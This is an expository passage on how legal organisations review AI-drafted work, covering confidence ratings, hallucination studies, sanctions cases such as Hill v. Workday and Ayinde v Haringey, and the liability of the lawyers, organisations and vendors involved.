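An organisation that can't review everything might have the model rate its confidence in each answer, and have reviewers check only the answers with low ratings. This works only if the model rates its wrong answers lower than its right ones. If a model rates every answer nine out of ten and is right 90% of the time, its ratings are accurate on average, but a reviewer can't use them to choose which answers to check.

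*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer tools on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, based on real cases with the names and dates removed. Each tool had to give a verdict, cite the supporting statute and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The last column shows how many of the errors a reviewer would have missed by checking only answers rated below nine.

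| Tool | Right | Wrong | Wrong, rated 9 or 10 | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 100% |

ChatGPT was highly confident in more than half of its errors, so a filter that relies on its confidence would miss those errors. John and colleagues report confident errors as a share of all 60 answers, 6.7% for ChatGPT, which makes the problem look rare.

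The test's prompt told the tools to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised the ratings. Four of seven is also a very small sample. The results don't include how many right answers scored below nine, so nobody can tell how much work the filter would have saved. A newer model or a more careful prompt might do better, but an organisation would have to prove that on its own cases before letting confident answers through.

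It is safer to select cases for review by how much harm an error would do and by warning signs that staff can see for themselves, such as a deadline within the week, a recently amended statute, a scan that the software could not read, or a recommendation to refuse someone help. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining cases would show whether this selection misses a type of error.

### Errors in legal research tools

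Tools built for lawyers have also made many mistakes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so the figures cover much more than invented cases. The vendors have since changed these products, so the rates may no longer hold.

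Newer tests give better results, though they used different questions and scoring. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested ChatGPT and three specialised tools on US legal research in 2025. All four scored around 80% for accuracy, compared with about 70% for lawyers working without AI. The two largest vendors did not take part. In the Indian test, Perplexity searched the internet for each answer and still did worse than ChatGPT. It once invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach when the statute required at least 30 days' written notice.

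A tool can therefore beat the average lawyer and still get one answer in five wrong, so the reviewer has to check each answer. Many people don't do this until they have had a bad experience. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had repeatedly met fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who never had. The bad experiences may have made them careful, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. Either way, an organisation shouldn't leave checking to each person's habits.

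### A checking order for the worker's appeal

The supervising lawyer begins with her five-minute list and then works through the draft in this order:

| Check | What she does | An error this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorities | Opens every statute and decision in a reliable legal source | A decision that does not exist, or one that does not support the point |
| 2. Quotations | Searches for the exact words and reads the sentences around them | A quotation that stops just before "unless" |
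| 3. Current law | Looks for amendments and later decisions, and confirms which version applied when the worker quit | A rule on good cause that the legislature has changed |
| 4. Facts | Finds each fact in the letter, the messages or the doctor's note | A claim that the worker asked for the night shift |
| 5. Deadlines | Counts again from the mailing date on the letter | A count that starts when the letter arrived |
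| 6. Omissions | Compares the draft with the file and her own list | An argument that never mentions the doctor's note |

The lawyer should confirm that the cited authorities exist before checking quotations, because an argument may have to be cut if its source doesn't. She should open the sources herself, since a model's answer about whether a case is real would also need checking. Software can do much of the quotation check, as the Default Assistant does by matching each quotation to the filing.

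A source can pass the first two checks and fail the third. In the Indian test, one question depended on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the court recalled in 2024. Meta AI treated the law as settled and rated its confidence in its answer at ten. The ruling is real and a quotation from it could be accurate, so only a search for later decisions would have revealed the problem.

Suppose the agency mailed the refusal on Thursday 1 October 2026, in a state that allows ten days from mailing to appeal. The period ends on Sunday 11 October. If the tool counts instead from Monday 5 October, when the letter arrived, it will give a deadline of 15 October, four days late. States may differ on whether a Sunday deadline moves to Monday, but the lawyer can avoid the question by filing on Friday 9 October. If nobody has filed the notice of appeal yet, she should check the deadline before doing any of the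 other checks.

She checks for omissions last because by then she knows the file. But she is also most tired then, and the draft has shaped her view of the case. The list she made at the start helps with both problems. She should also look for facts that hurt the worker's case, such as a message agreeing to try the night shift, because the referee may ask about them.

As a rough guess, a reviewer might need 16 minutes to open four authorities, four minutes to check the quotations and eight to search for newer law. Tracing the facts might take 15 minutes, checking the deadline two and looking for omissions ten. With the first five minutes, the review would take an hour. If the argument would take two hours to write by hand and prompting takes 15 minutes, the tool saves 45 minutes, minus any time spent on repairs. A supervising lawyer would do some of these checks on a paralegal's unaided draft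 too, so the tool probably adds less than an hour of review.

### Ben Green's argument against required oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policies requiring a human check can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the reviewer. The reviewer may also take the blame for faults that the agency or the builder caused.

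Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions with serious effects on people that rest solely on automated processing. Involving a person can take a decision outside that rule, but European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets human oversight duties for high-risk systems. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) warns that these guarantees may remain a formality, because hallucinations hide how a system reached its answer and over-reliance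 discourages people from asking. The paper makes a legal argument and reports no new measurements of how reviewers behave.

The evidence only partly supports Green's claim that people can't do the job. Human review clearly improved the model's drafts in Colorado, but in Los Angeles it added only about one percentage point to the tool's accuracy. Green wrote before ChatGPT, and many of the systems he had in mind gave officials a score or a prediction. A reviewer can compare a draft appeal with its sources, but she often has no way to check a risk score. His claim is therefore too broad for legal drafting, though it may hold where the reviewer is rushed, lacks the knowledge the tool draws on, or can't see the evidence behind its output.

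His second claim, that the human check gives a flawed system cover, is harder to test because it concerns how institutions behave. Caddy offers a mild example. The department says one lesson of the trial is that human review "mitigates AI hallucination and risk", but its published results don't show how many errors supervisors caught or missed. i.AI's head of AI capability was more careful, writing in a blog post quoted by UKAuthority that "we're trying to mitigate" those risks. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) recommends randomised trials where possible and reports that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tools. But i.AI's standard measures compare the tool's accuracy with a person's and don't include the share of errors that a supervisor catches.

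In July 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. A lawyer in the case had pointed out the errors to him, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits the judge with detecting them. The judge later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT and that the court had issued the draft before its usual checks. Because the opinion carried his name, readers had reason to believe that a judge stood behind it, even though those checks had not been done.

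These problems don't justify removing the reviewer, since the errors would then go straight to the claimant, but they do support Green's demand for evidence that review works before an agency relies on it. If Nevada's tool only just meets the 90% success rate in its contract, 100 of every 1,000 recommendations will be wrong. If referees catch nine in ten of those errors, ten claimants will get a wrong ruling, and if they catch half, 50 will. The agency could estimate how many errors referees catch by planting known ones in test files, and it should do so before telling claimants that a human referee protects them.

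## What the supervising lawyer and the organisation answer for

A lawyer who files a document is responsible for its contents, even if a paralegal or a model wrote it. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales have applied this rule to AI without new law, and they have also penalised supervisors who never read the document. The rule is easy to apply to a fabricated citation but harder to defend when an organisation gives one lawyer more drafts than she can read.

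### The duties in the United States

Each state sets its own rules of professional conduct, and most base them on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' association. In July 2024 the ABA explained in Formal Opinion 512 how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advice and doesn't bind courts or state regulators. It covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour to courts, supervision and fees. The ABA holds that a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she spends, so she can't bill three hours for a draft that took one.

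Competence means having the knowledge and taking the care that a task needs. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must understand what her AI tool can and can't do and keep that understanding up to date, but she doesn't have to become an expert in AI. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, the ABA says a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

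That is a sensible way to save time, but the test has to be large. If she checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the tool could still be getting up to one in ten wrong. The ABA also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking if the lawyer's past experience gives her good reason to trust it. This advice is risky because a lawyer who has never checked a tool's answers will remember it as reliable. The legal research products that Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested in 2024 made frequent errors.

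The duty of candour forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal, and requires her to correct one she has already made. A lawyer who files a fabricated citation believing it is real hasn't knowingly made a false statement, but she must correct it once the other side shows her that the case doesn't exist. Under the Model Rules, an agency deciding a contested claim is a tribunal, so in a state that follows them the duty applies at the worker's unemployment hearing as well as in court.

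Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a November 2026 decision in which Delaware's Court of Chancery sanctioned a partner at a Delaware law firm who had signed a brief containing fabricated quotations. After the other side found the quotations, the partner filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. The partner had blamed a paralegal's citation check for missing the errors.

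Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of everyone else who helps them. Managers must take measures that give reasonable assurance that people follow the rules, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the people they supervise do so. Rule 5.3 covers outside services as well as paralegals. In Opinion 512, the ABA applies it to AI tools from outside vendors and advises managers to set a clear policy on permitted uses and to train both lawyers and other staff.

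A supervising lawyer who routinely skips the check can be suspended as well as fined. *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), an article by the US law firm Duane Morris, describes Lnu v. Blanche, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states. Law graduates without licences had prepared legal arguments for two lawyers, who acknowledged that they didn't ordinarily verify the citations. The lawyers' briefs included nonexistent cases and distorted accounts of real ones. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both for six months. A legal-aid office where paralegals draft and a lawyer signs works in much the same way, so the case should worry any supervising lawyer who signs without checking.

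In federal civil cases, a lawyer also answers for the documents she signs. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Courts judge the inquiry by an objective standard, so honest belief doesn't excuse a lawyer who didn't check. Rule 11 wouldn't apply to the worker's hearing at the agency or to a later appeal in a state court, but state courts have their own rules on signatures.

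Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers unless the circumstances are exceptional. Delaware's version has a similar provision, and in Leiske v. Kidd the firm escaped sanctions because it had a clear AI policy. In Mattox v. Product Innovations Research, decided in October 2025, the firm had no such policy. A federal court in Oklahoma sanctioned three supervising lawyers and wrote that the absence of a policy "implicates" a firm. The legal reasons alone therefore justify having a written policy.

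Bar associations are still adding guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on tools that record and summarise conversations. A committee of the New York City Bar Association wants to add a national AI framework to the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. States could then adopt the framework as binding rules, which they can't do with a collection of opinions. But the existing rules have already been enough to sanction lawyers who didn't check AI-assisted work, so the main benefit would probably be consistency between states.

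### The managing lawyer in Hill v. Workday

In Hill v. Workday, a former employee sued the software company Workday in federal court in San Francisco. In July 2025, both sides filed a joint letter about a dispute over evidence. The employee's part cited a case that did not exist and misdescribed a real one. An associate at his law firm signed the letter, and the signature block also listed the firm's owner.

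The owner had not researched, drafted or read the letter. When the judge ordered the employee's lawyers to explain themselves, he assumed the order concerned only the associate. He didn't attend the hearing, and he missed a second order telling him to respond. The judge eventually accepted his explanations for both, but did not accept that staying out of the drafting had relieved him of responsibility. The judge wrote in *Order re: Response to Order to Show Cause by Attorney Webb* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every filing and check its citations.

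The associate had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters. The owner told the judge that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could hallucinate, although the owner had also read the company's disclaimer about its accuracy. He called the false citation a "single and isolated event". The judge replied that several fake citations are worse than one, but one is enough for a sanction.

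The judge could not use Rule 11 because it exempts disputes over the exchange of evidence. He relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers and on its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's rules of professional conduct. California's competence rule, as the order quotes it, covers only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated, so one careless mistake might not breach it. The supervision rule has no such threshold, and a supervisor can breach it by failing to make reasonable efforts to supervise, even if he didn't know what the associate had done.

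On 28 April 2026 the judge fined the owner $1,001, which he had to pay himself and not through the firm. California lawyers generally have to report court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which probably explains the amount. The owner also had to complete four hours of training, half of it on supervision, and send the order to every lawyer and paralegal at his firm.

By then the firm had bought citation-checking software, started weekly training sessions and flown ten staff to a legal technology conference in Boston. The judge gave the firm credit for this but had a "lingering concern" that the owner had described no procedure for checking the citations in briefs filed under his own name. A legal-aid organisation could easily make the same mistake, since it is simpler to arrange training than to set aside a regular hour each day for the supervising lawyer to open the cited cases.

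One trial judge's order does not bind other judges, but California's state courts have set a similar standard. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), an appeals court warned that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Under that standard, a supervising lawyer who submits the worker's case to a California court has to read and verify every cited authority herself, even if a paralegal has already done so.

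### Ayinde v Haringey

England's leading case, the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), began at Haringey Law Centre, a charity in north London that gives free legal help. Its client was a homeless man whose council had decided that he was not in priority need of housing. He wanted the council to house him while it reviewed that decision. When it didn't, the law centre asked the High Court to rule that the council had acted unlawfully. A paralegal worked on the claim under the centre's chief executive, a solicitor. They hired a pupil barrister, who was still in training, to write the legal argument.

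In her argument, she cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law requires a council to house someone during a review, when the statute only permits it to.

The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The paralegal and the law centre's solicitor both asked the barrister for copies that day, and the paralegal kept asking over the following weeks, but the barrister never supplied them. Meanwhile, the council's solicitor wrote again to say that the cases did not exist. On 4 March the barrister sent the paralegal a draft reply, told her that she was still learning, and asked if the paralegal or the solicitor could review it. The solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it. The reply called the errors "cosmetic" and refused to explain them.

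By the April hearing, the council had housed the man but still wanted its costs for dealing with the false citations. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and required the matter to go to their regulators. Two High Court judges then considered whether the lawyers deserved further penalties, and ruled on 6 June 2025.

| | What the judges found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
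| Barrister | Her conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, and she had no coherent explanation for it | £2,000 in costs and referral to the Bar Standards Board, but no contempt proceedings |
| Solicitor | He had not deliberately misled the court, but his response to the council's warnings was inadequate | Referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) |
| Paralegal | She was not at fault in any way | Nothing |
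| Law centre | It was overstretched, which made professional standards all the more important | £2,000 in costs |

Nobody established that the barrister in Ayinde had used AI, although people often describe it as a case about invented AI citations. She denied using it, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, and the judges did not decide which had happened. They chose not to start contempt proceedings partly because she was so junior and partly because of open questions about her training and supervision. She said nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers (the group of barristers she trained with) disputed this.

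The law centre had never checked citations from barristers, because it relied on their expertise. The judges asked the SRA to look at how the solicitor had responded to the council's letters and whether he had made sure the barrister was competent to do the work. An organisation that hires an outside lawyer therefore remains responsible for work she has signed, particularly after someone has warned it about an error. The law centre now requires staff to check every citation from a barrister.

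The paralegal came close to taking some of the blame. She had sent the reply that called the errors cosmetic, so at the April hearing she appeared to have written it. The two High Court judges cleared her after seeing internal emails and notes of her phone calls, which legal privilege had kept confidential until then. An organisation can protect its staff by recording who drafted, checked and approved each filing.

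### Research from clients and the count of cases

In the same ruling, the judges dealt with Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank, where AI was undoubtedly involved. The client, who was claiming £89.4 million, had done his own legal research with public AI tools and other online sources. His solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application. The High Court referred the solicitor to the SRA and called it "extraordinary" that he had relied on his client for legal research.

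More legal-aid clients will bring in research from a chatbot. If the warehouse worker arrives with three helpful decisions that ChatGPT found, the organisation has to check them as carefully as it checks its own tool's output.

People without lawyers account for 37 of the 64 UK cases in Sargeant's count to May 2026, which leaves at most 27 involving lawyers or other advisers. These figures can't show which group makes more mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. They are also a minimum, since the count includes only false citations that someone noticed. The cases involving lawyers are more worrying, because a lawyer's signature gives the court and the client a reason to trust the document.

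### What the court expects of leaders

In Ayinde, the judges said that publishing guidance had not been enough. They called for "practical and effective measures" from people with leadership responsibilities, such as the managing partners of law firms and the heads of barristers' chambers. They warned that in future cases the court would ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities. The chief executive of a law centre has a similar role, although the judges did not mention law centres in that passage.

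Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey*, a commentary on the case, advises managers to be ready to show the SRA evidence of approved tools, training and oversight. For a legal-aid organisation, the most convincing evidence would probably be a record of checks on real filings, including the errors staff caught, because a signed policy shows only that staff knew what they were supposed to do.

Even if an organisation bans chatbots, AI can still enter its work through ordinary search engines. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations And Professional Liability* describes a 2026 immigration case in which a firm cited a Court of Appeal decision that did not exist. The adviser responsible first denied using AI, then accepted that the citation might have come from the AI features in Google's search engine. He also admitted putting confidential client correspondence into an online AI tool. Staff training should therefore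 cover search engines as well as the tools the organisation has bought.

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that courts require a declaration when someone has used AI to prepare a witness statement or expert report (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). If the courts adopt this, an organisation will need to know which of its statements were first drafted by AI.

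### Unqualified staff after Mazur

Legal-aid work depends heavily on people who are not lawyers, and for several months it was unclear how much they could lawfully do in English court cases. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to "carry on the conduct of litigation" in England and Wales without authorisation. In 2025 the High Court ruled in Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys that an unqualified employee could support a solicitor conducting litigation, but could not conduct it herself, even under the solicitor's supervision. Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks* explains that the case grew out of a dispute over unpaid legal fees, in which a firm's head of commercial litigation had signed a court document without a practising certificate.

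The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026. Its official summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), explains that an unqualified person may carry out any litigation task on behalf of an authorised individual, such as a solicitor, who keeps responsibility for the task and arranges proper supervision. In law, the solicitor then conducts the litigation. Some tasks need the solicitor's approval beforehand, but for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough. The judges also confirmed that law centres' usual way of working is lawful.

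According to the judgment itself (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), law centres do not need authorisation under the Act, although law firms do. A law centre's solicitors are still subject to professional discipline, as Ayinde shows. Regulators may therefore find it easier to act against a law centre's solicitor than against the centre that decided how much work to give her.

The Mazur ruling is about people, and its meaning for software is less clear. Before the appeal, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked the SRA to explain how the case applied to AI. The law firm CMS advised firms to wait for guidance and, until then, to leave decisions such as starting a case or choosing authorities to qualified staff. According to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, the founder of Garfield, an AI-driven firm that recovers small debts, argued that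 software is not a "person" under the Act and so can't conduct litigation, and that a solicitor oversees every case anyway.

He is probably right that software can't commit the offence, but that leaves open who is conducting the litigation. The Court of Appeal read "carry on" to mean directing, controlling and taking responsibility for the work. If a solicitor does all three, the tool is much like a paralegal's word processor. If a tool starts court cases and no qualified person takes responsibility for them, the people running it may be conducting litigation unlawfully.

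Under Ayinde, lawyers who rely on AI research have to check it against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone else did the research. So Mazur should not be read as permission to check only a sample of a model's legal research. If one routine file contains a fabricated citation, a solicitor who samples one file in ten has a 90% chance of missing it. A solicitor can follow both rulings by sampling her paralegal's routine work and making sure that someone has opened every authority in every file.

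### Who should take the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues that people often blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control over what went wrong, takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

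One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those. But the automation also contributed, because it had done most of the flying until then and disconnected at the hardest moment.

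A supervising lawyer can end up in a similar position. She didn't build the tool, and she may not have chosen it or decided how many cases the office takes. She may also lose the skill she needs to check the tool. In Hill v. Foundation Media, a federal judge in New York warned in September 2026 that relying too much on AI could stunt young lawyers' development, and suggested that firms consider having a person write the first draft. The Minnesota trial found no such harm in the short term.

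One could object that a lawyer can always refuse to sign. She usually has days to decide, and nothing goes to the court until she approves it, whereas the pilots had minutes to act and could not leave the aircraft.

This reply is hard to rebut when the problem is fabricated citations. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and the judges in Ayinde noted that anyone can do this on the National Archives' website. The supervisors in Hill v. Workday and Lnu v. Blanche had full control over whether they checked the citations, and they didn't check them.

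A supervising lawyer has less control over other errors. She can review the worker's hearing argument carefully and still overlook a message that the tool left out. The professional duties mostly allow for this, because they require reasonable inquiry and reasonable efforts, which a lawyer can make without catching every error. A lawyer who compared the draft with the file and kept a note of what she did would have a good defence to a complaint about her conduct, although the worker might still lose the benefit.

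Elish's argument also poorly describes how courts have treated the most junior people. At least within the legal profession, courts have been willing to look above them for whoever should have been in charge. The judges in Ayinde cleared the paralegal and referred her supervisor to his regulator. In Hill v. Workday, the judge sanctioned the associate first and then the owner of the firm.

The argument that a lawyer can refuse to sign is weakest when her caseload is heavy. Suppose she has 25 hours a week for review and each hearing argument takes an hour to check, so she can properly sign 25. If a new tool lets the paralegals produce 40, she can either give each one about 37 minutes or leave 15 unsigned. Refusing one bad draft is an ordinary part of her job, but refusing 15 every week is a dispute with her employer about staffing, and some of those clients may go to their hearings without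 a written argument.

A supervising lawyer is still expected to refuse work she lacks the time to do competently, because the official commentary on the Model Rules tells lawyers to control their workload so that they can handle each matter competently. Courts have shown little sympathy for lawyers who say they lacked time. In Davis v. Marion County (2025), a federal court in Indiana sanctioned a lawyer who said that he had been too busy to review a paralegal's draft carefully. The judges in Ayinde accepted that the law centre was overstretched but still referred its solicitor to his regulator. They also noted that legal aid had paid for both him and the barrister.

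This strictness is right for the client. A homeless man needs accurate legal work as much as a bank does, and if a heavy caseload excused false citations, the poorest clients would have the least protection. But the strictness puts pressure on the person who signs, while the managers who set the caseload may face none. It is better to refuse work at intake, before the organisation has promised anyone an argument. In the example, the organisation should accept only the 25 cases a week that the lawyer can review, and use the paralegals' spare time for work that needs less of the lawyer's time.

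Elish's warning fits the Delaware case best. The firm's policy helped it avoid sanctions, and only the partner was sanctioned. That may have been fair, because the partner had defended the errors after the other side pointed them out. But a policy requiring staff to check every citation costs almost nothing to write, while the hours of checking are expensive. If an organisation has such a policy but allows 37 minutes for an hour's work, the policy shields it from sanctions while the lawyer answers for the errors.

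A court can guard against this by asking how much time the organisation gave its lawyers for the checks it required. The judges in Ayinde allowed for that question when they asked for practical and effective measures. A supervising lawyer with too many drafts should also tell her managers in writing how many she can review each week, and keep a copy, because records of that kind cleared the paralegal in Haringey.

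## What the builder answers for

The court in Hill v. Workday fined the law firm's owner despite a sales representative's assurance about CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters, which sells the tool, was not a party to the case. A customer who wants the builder to share a loss has to bring a separate claim, and most such claims face two obstacles. The loss is usually money rather than an injury or damaged property, and a lawyer was supposed to check the output before anyone relied on it.

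Suppose an update to the warehouse worker's tool breaks the feature that reads photographs. The doctor's note disappears from her file without a warning, neither the paralegal nor the supervising lawyer notices that it is missing, and she loses $6,000 in benefits. The fault lies with the vendor, or perhaps with the developer of the underlying model, but neither company dealt with her.

### What the vendor's contract covers

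Only the organisation has a contract with the vendor, and vendors write these contracts to leave the risk of a wrong answer with the customer. The general terms Thomson Reuters has used for its legal products make the customer responsible for reviewing the output and for any decision based on it. They also limit the company's annual liability to roughly what the customer pays for the product in 12 months.

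OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped the company's liability at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100. Users agree not to rely on ChatGPT "as a substitute for professional advice", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have also prohibited tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A lawyer who doesn't review the tool's output may have broken the builder's rules as well as her profession's, which makes it harder for her to blame the builder.

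A cap leaves the most loss uncovered when one fault affects many clients. If the organisation pays $12,000 a year for the tool and the broken update costs 20 clients $6,000 each, the total loss is $120,000. The vendor would owe at most $12,000, or 10% of that, and only if the organisation has suffered a loss of its own, for example because the clients have claimed against it.

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. Vendors of AI tools commonly offer one for copyright claims, but that would not cover a claim from a client who lost her benefit because of a bad draft. An organisation should check what the indemnity leaves out and whether the organisation has promised to indemnify the vendor in return.

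Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, courts in England and Wales can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a company's standard terms. In St Albans v International Computers Ltd, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1996, faulty software had led a council to overestimate the number of people liable for a local tax and set the tax too low. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, but the supplier was insured for £50 million. The courts held the cap unreasonable, and the council recovered about £685,000. US courts are generally more willing to enforce caps between businesses, though many states make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence.

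Negotiating before signing is more reliable than hoping a judge will strike out the liability cap. The organisation could ask for a cap based on the vendor's insurance instead of its fees, and for notice before the vendor changes the model. It should also get any important sales promise into the contract, because standard terms often provide that the written agreement replaces everything said beforehand. A promise that the tool will flag every file it can't read is more useful than a promise of accuracy, because both sides can tell whether the vendor kept it.

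### Suing for negligence

A negligence claim does not require a contract, so the worker could sue the vendor herself. She would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss the law compensates. Courts in the United States and in England are reluctant to make anyone pay a stranger for purely financial loss. For example, a driver who carelessly blocks the road outside a shop usually doesn't have to pay for the lost sales, though he would have to pay if he injured the shopkeeper.

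The law makes exceptions for people who supply information that others rely on. In England, the House of Lords held in Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964) that someone who takes on responsibility for giving careful advice can owe a duty of care even without a contract. Many US states allow a similar claim against a business that supplies false information to guide a limited group of people. The vendor would reply that it supplied a drafting tool to lawyers and never took on responsibility for their clients.

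Someone who uses a chatbot without a lawyer may have a better case. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1990), a surveyor working for a mortgage lender had to compensate a home buyer who had relied on his report, even though there was a disclaimer. The House of Lords thought it unreasonable to expect the buyer of a modest house to pay for a second survey. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer is in much the same position when a chatbot tells her to get independent advice. But the surveyor was paid to inspect that particular house, while a chatbot's builder may not know the tenant exists.

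In the worker's case, the vendor would also argue that the real cause was her lawyer's failure to compare the draft with the file. This argument is strong for a fabricated citation, which anyone can look up, but weaker for the missing note. Courts usually ask whether the later mistake was foreseeable, and a builder that advertises human review as its safeguard should know that reviewers often miss what a tool fails to flag. A court could divide the loss between the vendor and the organisation. Proving the vendor's share would probably require its test records and an expert witness, which could easily cost more than the $6,000.

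### Product liability in the EU and the United States

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, except free open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

The directive removes several obstacles from the earlier routes. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, so a cap like the one in the example would not limit an injured person's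 claim.

But the directive does not cover lost benefits. Article 6 lists the damage it covers as death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude liability for pure economic loss on its own. If an EU worker lost €6,000 in benefits because the tool dropped her doctor's note, she could prove the defect and still recover nothing under the directive.

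She might have a stronger claim if losing the benefit caused a medically recognised illness, since the directive covers the illness and the financial losses that follow from it. She would have to show that the defect caused the illness, and could still struggle to claim the original benefit, because she lost it before she became ill. She could also still sue under national contract and negligence law, but would face the obstacles those claims involve.

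A builder may also argue that a wrong legal answer is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. That defence should work better for the publisher of an electronic law book than for the vendor of a program that failed to read a file. An AI's misstatement of the law falls somewhere between these cases, and courts have not yet decided whether the defence covers it.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and also tends to exclude purely financial loss. Builders dispute whether it applies to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed with product claims about the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app. But in suits over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Both disputes concern deaths,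 and a ruling that chatbots are products would not by itself help someone who has lost only money.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

A consumer-protection authority can act against a builder over its promises without proving that any customer lost a case. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether the service drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer. The FTC also said that the company had not hired any lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of the legal features.

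The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 14 January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the order, it may not claim that a product works like a human lawyer unless it has evidence from tests "conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons". It also may not mislead customers about whether a product will save them legal fees. The order normally lasts 20 years.

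The evidence requirement is the most useful part for other buyers, because they can ask their own vendors for tests that would meet the FTC's standard, run on documents like those in their cases. A demonstration on three well-chosen files would not meet that standard.

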